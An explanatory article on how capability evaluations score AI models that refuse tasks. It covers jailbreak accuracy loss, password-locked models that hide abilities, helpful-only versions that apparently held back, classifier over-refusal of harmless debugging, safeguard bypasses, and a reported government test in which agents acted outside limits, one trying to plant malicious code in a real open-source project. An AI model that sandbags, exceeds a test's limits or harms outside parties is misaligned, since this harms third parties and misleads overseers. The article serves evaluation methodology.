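jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / baseline accuracy

The baseline is the accuracy of the same model without its refusal behaviour, so measuring the tax requires tasks with known answers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. Nikolić and colleagues got both by making models refuse harmless questions. For example, they instructed Llama 3.1 70B not to answer mathematics questions, and it refused 99.6% of a set of school problems. Without the instruction, it had solved 93.9% of them.

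The eight attacks tested reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%, and attacks that overcame refusals about equally often could differ greatly in how much accuracy they removed. On the school problems, the most damaging attack removed 91% of the 70B model's accuracy, leaving it able to solve only about 8% of them. Simply countermanding the instruction to refuse didn't reduce accuracy, so the model could still solve the problems and the attacks themselves caused the loss.

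For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing safety training. They reworded school problems to seem to be about bombs or drug trafficking, without changing the arithmetic. Because even harmless wording might confuse a model if it is strange, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form. Attacks that got Haiku to answer the harmful-sounding versions reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

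The definition measures accuracy only on questions the model answered after the attack, while the baseline covers all questions. If an attack works mainly on easy questions, the tax will look too small. An evaluator who calculates a success rate only from the retries that produced an answer has the same problem.

Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama models of three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and found that the tax was similarly high across them for most attacks. They concluded that the tax is no lower for more capable models, but results from newer models contradict this.

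### Smaller losses in more capable models

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models in May 2026. They used five sets of harmless science questions, most of them about biology, so they could compare each model's accuracy with and without the attack. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. The table shows the scores behind these averages:

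| Question set | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, attacked | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Two thirds of the points Opus 4.6 lost were on CloningScenarios, a set of long problems about planning laboratory work with DNA. It lost an average of only 3.5% on the other four sets. The most effective attack against current safeguards lowered its score by about 2% across all five.

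One reason for the trend is that weaker models often failed to understand the altered request, so they never attempted the question. This may also help explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no improvement with model size, since their attacks and models were different.

Accuracy generally fell more on questions that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five question sets, which also differ in other ways. The amount of text an attack added was a better predictor of the loss, and attacks that added more text lowered accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69). This suggests that evaluators who modify a request should change as little as possible.

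The 7.7% figure is probably lower than an evaluator would see with a single modified prompt. For every attack, Zhu and colleagues tried ten prompts and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. Using one fixed prompt would have lowered the attacked scores by several points in most cases. They also assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 attacks do not defeat Anthropic's current filters.

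Attacks may reduce agents' scores much more than they reduce scores on question sets. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on 30 open-ended biology tasks, first with no attack and then with each of nine attacks. It scored 58.6% without an attack and lost an average of 40% of that score with one, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the attack. The two released configurations of Opus 4.6 lost 8% and 11% on the question sets. Attacks written for single questions are awkward to adapt to agents, and Zhu and colleagues think a more skilled attacker might preserve more of the model's ability.

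They recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release. Conversely, if a model fails after a modified retry, evaluators cannot assume that the change did not hurt its performance just because the model is strong, particularly in agent tests. No single correction factor would work for every case, so evaluators need to measure how much performance drops for the specific model, change and type of task.

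### Multiple choice and open questions

Changing a question's format can remove refusals without any attack. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers removed the answer options, rephrased the questions where necessary, and put each open question to Llama 3.1 8B ten times and to Qwen3 8B eight times.

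Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice version. Llama refused 10.1% of its 36,680 attempts at the open questions, and Qwen refused 1.3% of 29,344. Llama's refusals were concentrated on certain questions, some of which it refused in most of its ten attempts. But it answered these questions correctly in multiple-choice form about as often as those it never refused, so refusal was not a sign that these models lacked the knowledge.

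The answer options mattered less than the instruction that usually comes with them, to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, adding this instruction lowered the probability of a refusal from about 50% to 5%, judging by the first word of the response. Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten parts of the model that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, still far below 50%, so competition from these parts explains only some of the effect. The same experiment did not bring back refusals in Qwen. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

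An evaluator could turn a refused question into a multiple-choice one and get an answer, but the new question tests a different ability. Recognising the right answer among four is easier than producing it, and random guessing scores 25%. In the running example, if a model knew nothing about the refused 30% of tasks, guessing would raise its score by 7.5 points, from 35% to 42.5%. Testing accepted questions in both formats would show how much the format changes the score. Many agent tasks, such as breaking into a practice system, have no multiple-choice equivalent.

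The format effect also means that a high multiple-choice score on hazardous questions does not show that the model would give the same information in ordinary use. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones.

### Mentioning that it is a test

Evaluators might also tell a model that it is being tested, hoping it will cooperate. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* that the effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for.

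Researchers took 52 harmful requests on which Qwen3-32B often remarked that somebody might be testing it. For each request, they chose a response without such a remark, inserted one into the model's reasoning, and had the model continue from there 50 times. The model refused 48.8% of the time when the inserted sentence suggested a test of its ability to follow complex instructions, 58.7% when the sentence mentioned only a test, and 70.7% when it suggested a test of the model's ability to refuse.

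Ten of the eleven specific sentences changed refusals in the direction the researchers had predicted. The size of the effect varied greatly between requests. Removing the 21 requests that contributed most to the 21.9-point difference between the extremes reduced that difference to 4.6 points.

Every inserted sentence, including those about capabilities, made refusals more common than in the original responses. Telling a model about a test could therefore increase refusals. The experiment doesn't settle this, because Zhuang and Aranguri inserted the sentences into the model's reasoning, and adding them to the request might have a different effect. They also used requests that had made the model unusually suspicious.

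They also warn against a causal reading of one of their tables. In another experiment, they cut off the model's reasoning just before or just after a remark about a test and let it continue. When they cut before a remark about capabilities, continuations that again mentioned a test refused 54.0% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the others. This difference doesn't show that the mention caused the extra refusals, because the model's own behaviour decided which group each continuation was in, and whatever led it to mention a test may also have led it to refuse. The same reasoning applies to retries. If modified retries that draw an answer succeed more often than other samples, the change may have helped, or the model may have been more willing to answer the easier tasks.

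### Prompting and fine-tuning

When changing the prompt doesn't work, evaluators with enough access can train the model further. Testing how well this recovers hidden abilities requires knowing what the model can really do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) therefore used models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers then tried to recover those abilities without the password.

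Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough, even if they covered only a narrow subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This often worked too, but less reliably.

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper, compared several methods on the same kind of locked model. Fine-tuning worked best, prompting methods such as giving the model worked examples did reasonably well, and steering the model's internal activity was ineffective. Failing to bring out an ability by prompting is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it than failing by fine-tuning.

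These models had deliberately hidden abilities, so a model with ordinary safety training may respond differently. The closest evidence on refusals comes from Nikolić and colleagues, who retrained the models they had taught to refuse. Retraining restored the answers and largely preserved accuracy, which supports METR's earlier guess that a little fine-tuning would remove most refusals. But retraining requires access to the model's weights or to a training service. It also produces a new version of the model, so evaluators still have to check its performance on tasks the original accepted.

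### Testing a version that does not refuse

Developers can avoid retries by testing a helpful-only version, which has the model's general training but not the training to refuse harmful requests. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it removed "safeguards and other harmlessness training" from such versions. Turning off the filters around a released model is a smaller change, because the model itself can still refuse.

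| Version | What can still refuse | Who can usually test it |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | The model and its filters | Any customer |
| Released model, some filters off | The model and any remaining filters | The developer and approved partners |
| Helpful-only version | The model, though rarely | Mainly the developer |

Testing a helpful-only version can show what a model is able to do when the released version refuses. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so testing it alone would have left the question open. The helpful-only version attempted the task and fell well short of the ability needed. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for this test again in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

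Safeguards can also hide progress from one model to the next. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most tasks. With safeguards, the two models performed about equally.

Sometimes the less restricted version is a product. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Most outside evaluators can therefore test Fable 5's refusals but not what the model can do without those safeguards. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to versions without refusal training, because measuring the jailbreak tax on truly harmful tasks requires such a version.

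A helpful-only version comes from a different training run than the released model, or from a different stage of the same run, so refusals are not the only difference between the two. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots as well as the final release candidate, and a snapshot from early in training may be weaker than the final model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage describing Anthropic's check of 1,000 transcripts for refusals and low effort. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, a helpful-only snapshot, and the final model, so a figure for the whole sample would not describe any one of them.

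Removing refusal training could also change performance on other tasks, though evidence suggests the effect is small. Nikolić and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse mathematics and then tested it on social science and humanities questions. It answered 84.6% correctly, compared with 83.6% before this training. The experiment covered only one small model and one narrow kind of refusal, so developers should still compare the helpful-only and released versions on tasks that neither refuses.

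A helpful-only version may also hold back, so evaluators still need to scan for refusals and low effort. In two of the Mythos 5 transcripts, the helpful-only version's reasoning suggested that it was holding back.

In some tests, OpenAI identifies refusals and counts them as successes to get an upper bound, according to a passage from the GPT-6 Astra system card in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. In the running example, this upper bound is the best case of 65%. If the next model refused 40% of tasks and was no more capable, its upper bound would rise to 70%. The commentary suggests that a few large jumps in Astra's results came from this adjustment. Testing a helpful-only version would show whether the model's ability had grown.

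### Government tests with safeguards turned off

Government institutes can sometimes get less restricted versions of models from developers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the UK institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. The institute wants to find out what a model could do, including when used by someone planning a cyberattack.

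Removing safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity test, and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the tests with disabled cyber misuse filters included Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

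According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute stressed that these configurations were not commercially available and did not reflect ordinary public use. The same qualification applies to capability scores from such tests. An evaluator who automatically retries with fewer safeguards also needs stronger containment for the retries than for the first attempts.

Safeguards can change even when the evaluator does nothing. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update to reduce mistaken blocks (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In the company's tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model after the update. The model kept its name, so an evaluator who recorded a refusal on 6 August and resent the same request two days later would have called this an identical retry, although the safeguards had changed.

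## When a different model answers the refused request

A fallback switches to a different model without changing the request or the safeguards. The task usually gets a real attempt, but the score then measures a combination of two models. How much each contributed depends on how often and how early the filter was triggered.

### From refusal to answer

Anthropic introduced a fallback mechanism with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Evaluators turn it on by adding a `fallbacks` setting to their requests. They can name up to three models to try in order, or choose "default" and let Anthropic pick a model according to the refusal category. Suppose an evaluator has named Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5. Anthropic handles a refused request in three steps:

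1. A safety classifier declines the request to Fable 5.
2. Anthropic's servers run the same request on Opus 4.8.
3. Opus 4.8 answers, and the evaluator receives a single response with a normal stop reason.

The response's `model` field names Opus 4.8. A marker in the answer shows where the models switched and gives the category of the refusal. The `usage.iterations` list records both attempts. If every model in the chain declines, the evaluator receives the last refusal. Only a classifier refusal triggers a fallback, so if Fable 5 writes a refusal itself, the evaluator receives that refusal.

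Both attempts happen within one call, so a scanner that reads only the stop reason finds no refusal. Inspect's `retry_refusals` option repeats the request only if the fallback model also declines. When a classifier refuses a request, fallback sends it to another model instead of retrying it on Fable 5, so the evaluator never learns whether Fable 5 would have answered on a second try.

Rate limits and streaming can both change the score. The fallback model has its own rate limit, and when an evaluation exceeds it, Anthropic returns the refusal instead of trying the fallback. The same task could therefore count as a failure when an evaluator runs 200 samples at once but as a success with 20. When the filter interrupts an answer partway, Opus 4.8 continues from what Fable 5 had written if the evaluator's software streams the text, meaning it receives the text as the model writes. Otherwise,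 Opus 4.8 starts the answer over.

### Sticky routing

The text that triggered the filter often stays in an agent's conversation, so the filter will probably refuse the next request too. To avoid paying for such attempts, Anthropic uses sticky routing. Its servers record which model answered after a fallback and send later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour.

One refusal early in a run can therefore hand most of the work to another model. If an agent takes 40 steps and the filter has a 2% chance of flagging each step, about 55% of runs will contain at least one refusal. A fallback model that answered only the flagged steps would handle 2% of all steps on average. With sticky routing, it also answers every step after the first refusal, which raises its share to 32%.

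The filter's refusals in biology typically interrupted Claude Fable 5.1 after only a few commands. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* recommends turning on a fallback model to avoid losing progress. This works well for a biologist who wants a finished analysis, but in an evaluation the fallback produces a sample that Fable 5.1 began and another model mostly completed.

Such a sample may not represent the second model either. That model takes over the first model's conversation, along with any files and results. It also lacks part of the record, because only Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's stored reasoning, and Anthropic removes it before passing the conversation to any other model. The second model might do worse than if it had started the task itself, or better if the first model had already solved the hard part.

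Sticky routing is also not guaranteed. Anthropic warns that its servers may try the requested model again at any time, so a run can switch back to it. This might happen when a command takes longer than an hour, since the routing record could expire before the agent's next request.

When an evaluation samples the same task ten times, a filter refusal on the first request of one sample might send the other nine straight to the fallback model. This is because Anthropic recognises a conversation by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its opening text, which is often identical across samples of the same task. Anthropic's documentation does not cover this case. Evaluators could check for it by looking for samples that the requested model never started.

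### What Inspect records

In Inspect, the `--fallback-models` option turns on fallback. For each response, Inspect logs the model that the evaluator requested and the model that answered. The logs also distinguish a refusal from the sticky routing that follows it:

| Turn | Model that answered | Attempts listed | Handoffs in Inspect's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | No fallback recorded |
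| Refusal, then fallback | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 |
| Sticky routing | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 only | Empty list |

Inspect also adds up the fallbacks in each sample and can show the total as a column in the results. The total includes sticky turns, so a count of 30 could mean 30 refusals or one refusal followed by 29 turns of sticky routing. It also includes fallbacks from subagents and any models that grade the answers, so a sample can have a fallback even if the main agent never triggered the filter.

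UK AISI's example scanner finds every response from a fallback model and attaches the explanation that the original model "refused this request". This is wrong for sticky turns, because those requests were never sent to the original model. To count refusals, an evaluator should exclude turns with an empty handoff list. UK AISI's documentation also states that the refusal category is unavailable once a fallback has answered, but Anthropic's current interface includes it in the marker.

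The option works only on Anthropic's own service. On the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Inspect prints a warning and ignores the option. The same command can therefore produce a blended score on one platform and a score in which refusals count as failures on another.

### How evaluators scored Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, independent evaluators had to decide what to do with answers from Opus 4.8, the fallback model. According to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, and in the rest Fable 5 performed essentially like Claude Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart.

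Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models on a common set of benchmarks, counted every answer, whichever model gave it. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index with a score of 64.9. About 8% of the tasks used fallback, most of them science questions. Artificial Analysis reported this rate with the score but did not give a score that excluded the fallback answers.

The blend could affect some rankings. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the combination scored 53%, with fallback on 9% of the questions. Fable 5 itself therefore answered between 44% and 53% of the questions correctly. Opus 4.8 alone scored just under 46%. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the flagged questions as on the rest, it contributed about 4 points, and Fable 5 would still have led with refusals counted as failures. But the published figures don't rule out Fable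 5 falling behind under that scoring.

Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, calculated scores both with and without the fallback answers. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied 37.6 of the 93.2 points, or two fifths of the correct answers.

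These two scores also limit how often fallback occurred. Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 37.6% of the questions, since it got that many right, and at most 44.4%, since Fable 5 answered the other 55.6% correctly by itself. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. Its low score of 55.56% is almost entirely due to a very high refusal rate, rather than weak science knowledge.

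A broad average can hide such an effect. According to *The Batch*, counting refusals as failures lowered the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Readers who saw only the index would have had little reason to suspect that Opus 4.8 had answered so many GPQA Diamond questions.

More generally, let *d* be the share of tasks that used fallback, *g* the success rate on those tasks, and *a* the success rate on the others. Then

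blended score = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dg*

The first term is the first-attempt score, so the fallback answers add *dg*. This gain increases when the filter flags more tasks and when the fallback model is better at them. It doesn't measure how the requested model would have done on those tasks. A developer could raise a model's blended score just by giving it a stronger fallback.

In its own hacking tests, Anthropic avoided blending the two models' results by running Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on these tasks. With fallback turned on, the result would have included Opus 4.8's work, so it could not have been used to judge whether the filters contained Fable 5's abilities.

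The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks, separated the samples instead. They ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, which switched to Opus 4.8 partway through flagged tasks. Claude Code noted the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates:

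| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by Fable 5 without a switch | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | – | – |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | – |

The first row is the most useful comparison, provided the evaluators scored all three models on the same tasks, as the article's description implies. It suggests that Fable 5 was well ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks that didn't trigger the filter. The 17.6% is harder to interpret without Opus 4.8's score on the diverted tasks when it worked on them from the start, which would show whether taking over midway helped or hurt.

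The article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which doesn't fit the table. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest had 22.8%, the overall rate would be 21.0%, not 22.0%. At the published rates, only about 15% of tasks would be in the diverted group. The evaluators may have defined refused and diverted tasks differently, or the overall figure may weight tasks unequally.

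Fallback rates are also difficult to compare because they use different units. Anthropic's 5% is a share of sessions, and the 8% that Artificial Analysis reported in June is a share of tasks. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 in September 2026, using the "default" setting that chose between Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, it reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens. The 8% and 4% figures don't show that fallback became half as common, because a flagged question with a short answer counts as a whole task but adds few tokens, while a long agent run that switches models at the start can add many.

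### Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench

The release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September produced the clearest example of how much fallback can contribute. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model ran with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and Vals AI also calculated what the scores would be if every task with a fallback counted as a failure. For two benchmarks it gave the number of tasks involved, from which the number of successes follows:

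| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with fallback | 195 of 262 | 23 of 267 |
| Blended score | 22.90% | 85.02% |
| Score with fallbacks as failures | 10.69% | 79.03% |
| Successes with fallback | 32 of 195 (16%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Successes without fallback | 28 of 67 (42%) | 211 of 244 (86%) |

Counting fallbacks as failures lowered the SRE Bench score from 22.90% to 10.69%, or from 60 successes out of 262 to 28. The other 32 successes must have involved a fallback. On two legal benchmarks, counting fallbacks as failures lowered the scores by only about one point each.

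Vals AI uses "tasks" to mean different things for the two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), so the 267 "tasks" are three runs of each. The 23 runs with fallback could come from as few as eight different tasks.

SRE Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) describe its construction in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. Each of the benchmark's 262 tasks is a different program file, and a model must pass six separate checks to solve one. The files come from only 19 programs. Sixteen of these have 16 versions each, half of them with added protection against analysis, and the other three have two versions each.

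Results for versions of the same program are likely to be similar, so 262 files provide less evidence than 262 unrelated tasks would. If the 67 results without fallback were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 42% success rate would be about 31% to 54%. The real uncertainty is larger, especially if those 67 files come from only a few programs.

The filter decided which tasks went into each group, so the 16% and 42% are not a comparison between the fallback models and Fable 5.1. Two equally capable models could produce the same rates. Suppose each solves 60% of the easy files and 10% of the hard ones. If the filter leaves the first model with 43 easy files and 24 hard ones, that model solves about 28 of 67, or 42%. If the second model receives the other 25 easy files and 170 hard ones, it solves 32 of 195, or 16%.

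Difficulty varies widely within SRE Bench. GPT-5.5 produced a gradable result for all 262 files, so refusals did not distort its scores. Of the six checks, it passed an average of 1.42 on network programs, 0.31 on simulated malware, and 0.11 on files with added protection. If Fable 5.1's filter flagged malware more often than network programs, for example, the tasks left to Fable 5.1 would have been easier on average.

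A filter can also remove a whole category of tasks from the results. Spence and colleagues obtained no gradable result from GPT-6 Astra on any of the 64 game files or the 6 firmware files, and they attribute its missing results to frequent refusals on safety grounds. The games are not obviously more dangerous than the malware, on which Astra did produce results, so guessing from a task's description whether a filter flagged it would be risky.

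Fable 5.1 may have worked for many steps on some of the 195 files with fallback before the first refusal. Vals AI's rule counts these files as failures even if Fable 5.1 did nearly all the work, so 10.69% may understate its contribution. The blended 22.90% may overstate that contribution because it includes work by the other models.

A fair comparison would run Opus 5 alone on every file and compare the two models on the 67 files where Fable 5.1 needed no fallback. Spence and colleagues did test Opus 5 separately, and it fully solved 12.5% of the files with gradable results, but their published totals don't show how many of those were among the 67. A separate run of the fallback model is also useful on Terminal-Bench, where Opus 5 alone scored 84.64%, one successful run fewer than the 85.02% for Fable 5.1 with fallbacks.

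The denominator can change the result too. Columbia DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* also credits Fable 5.1 with 60 solved files, but divides them by the 223 runs that produced a gradable result, which gives 26.9%. The paper says that Vals AI hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, and one of the paper's authors works there. The matching count suggests that these are the runs Vals AI reported, but doesn't prove it. If they are, other models contributed to more than half of the successes credited to Fable 5.1.

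One set of runs would then support four different scores:

| Score | Calculation | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 28 of 262 | Fallbacks as failures |
| 22.9% | 60 of 262 | All successes, over all files |
| 26.9% | 60 of 223 | All successes, over gradable runs |
| 41.8% | 28 of 67 | Only files without fallback |

None of these shows what Fable 5.1 could do without its filter. The closest available figure comes from Anthropic's internal tests of Mythos 5.1 with cyber safeguards turned off, where it fully solved 53.9% of the files per attempt. If Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do, the filter may have hidden a great deal of Fable 5.1's ability. But the internal tests also used a different agent program and had no limit on time or steps.

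GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of gradable files in the public test and 55.8% in the internal test. At most 8 of its 262 runs in the public test can have ended in a refusal, so refusals can explain only a small part of that 24-point increase. The agent program and the larger budget probably explain most of it. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 therefore can't simply be attributed to safeguards.

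### The same model name on different dates

Even if evaluators separate the two models' work correctly, the result may not hold for long. The August update to the biology safeguards was one of several changes that Anthropic made to Fable 5's filters in the model's first two months:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad filters | Frequent fallback to Opus 4.8 in biology and cybersecurity |
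| 1 July | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | More fallback on ordinary coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |

The model was unavailable from 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

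The fallback model also changed. Flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch and, according to Anthropic, to Opus 5 by 7 August. Blended biology scores from June and late August would therefore differ both in how often Fable 5 answered and in which model replaced it. Evaluators who name their own fallback model can keep it the same, as long as Anthropic still permits it.

Mercor, a company that publishes benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 before and after the July change. Its APEX-SWE benchmark has two parts. Integration tasks involve building and connecting systems, while Observability tasks involve finding faults from logs and other records. The June results come from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and the later ones from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*:

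| Test | June | After the return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 points |
| Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 points |
| Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 points |

Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The pattern fits this explanation, because Anthropic had said the classifier would flag work such as debugging more often. Scores on APEX-Agents, a separate benchmark of work in law, banking and consulting, barely changed.

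The size of the drop is more surprising. In June, Opus 4.8 had scored 26 points below Fable 5 on Observability. If Opus 4.8 performed at its usual level, it would have had to take over about three quarters of the tasks to cause a 19-point drop. Sticky routing makes such a share plausible, since one flagged log file could send the rest of a run to Opus 4.8. A smaller share would be enough if switching models midway lowered performance. Mercor did not publish a fallback rate, so its figures don't show which happened.

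Chance could also account for part of the change. Mercor gave the June score a margin of 6.2 points either way. If the later score has a similar margin and the two are independent, the true drop could be between about 2 and 20 points. Mercor also ran its June tests before the public launch and did not specify which filters were active, so some of the difference may come from filters already in place on launch day.

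Mercor's baseline for APEX-Agents shows another risk in comparing scores from different dates. In June, Mercor gave Fable 5 a score of 45.0%, with an average of 22.6 steps per run. In the later article, the original release has a score of 43.6% and an average of 14.3 steps. Mercor may have repeated the test or changed how it counted. The conclusion that this benchmark was unaffected holds with either baseline, because the new score of 43.3% is within the margin of error of both. If the baseline had changed more, it could have been impossible to tell whether a new filter or a new method caused a difference in scores.

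Scores can also rise without explanation. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in June, but cited 55.5% for the same model in September. Between the two dates, Anthropic greatly reduced biology fallbacks and introduced a stronger fallback model. Either change could have raised the score, as could a change in the test settings. The September announcement does not discuss the difference.

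The filters changed again with the next release. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. In Vals AI's test of Fable 5.1, three quarters of SRE Bench tasks still needed a fallback, which shows that an average over ordinary sessions predicts little about a specialised benchmark.

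Evaluators who save the fallback record for every sample can investigate a score change between two dates by first comparing the tasks that the requested model completed alone both times. If only the filters changed, scores on those tasks should stay about the same, and most of the change should come from tasks that used fallback on only one date. A drop on tasks that never used fallback would suggest a different cause, such as an update to the model or the agent program.

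## What to report when refused tasks are retried

The same set of runs can produce different scores, depending on how evaluators count refusals and which model's answers they include. Evaluators need to decide what the test is for before choosing a score, and then publish enough detail for readers to check that the score fits that purpose.

### Matching the score to the question

A test in which a model refuses tasks can answer at least three questions, and each calls for different retries:

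| Question | Suitable score | Suitable retries |
|---|---|---|
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Share of tasks solved when the model attempts them all, or bounds on that share | Fewer safeguards, or a changed request whose effect on performance the evaluators have measured |
| What does a user receive? | Share of tasks solved under the product's normal settings | Only those that the product or a typical user would make, including any fallback |
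| How well do the safeguards hold? | Share of refused tasks that the model solves after efforts to get past the refusal | Identical and modified retries, with fallback turned off |

Identical retries are rarely enough to measure a model's ability without safeguards, because filters tend to block the same tasks every time. Falling back to another model measures that model instead. A helpful-only version is usually the best choice, but it doesn't always score highest. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite an OpenAI model that did better on two such tests with its safeguards than without them. They suggest that helpful-only training may have weakened the version without safeguards, and they recommend testing both versions.

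To measure what a user receives, evaluators should handle refusals the way the product does. If the product passes refused requests to a second model, the score should combine both models' results, because the user gets the second model's answer. If the product displays the refusal, the task should count as a failure. Most users would not retry a refused request ten times, so a score that allows ten retries would not reflect what they receive.

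To measure safeguards, evaluators treat the refusals themselves as the result. Even identical retries matter, because if a filter randomly lets through one in ten repeats of a request, a person who sends it 22 times has a 90% chance of getting an answer. Evaluators should count correct answers, not just non-refusals. They should also report how much effort they put in, because a safeguard that withstands an hour of attempts may fail after a month.

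GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench with refusals counted as failures and 87.2% from a verified account. A government that wanted to know how much a stolen copy could help an attacker would find the lower figure falsely reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues warn that many safeguards are fairly easy to get around. They also criticise developers who publish only the scores of models with safeguards, which can understate how dangerous a model would be once somebody bypasses them.

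The higher score can also mislead readers, because it describes a system that ordinary customers can't use. A company that bought access because of that score would find that the model declined most of the work. A reader worried about misuse might assume that anyone could get that level of help. Evaluators can prevent both mistakes by publishing both scores and stating which system each one describes.

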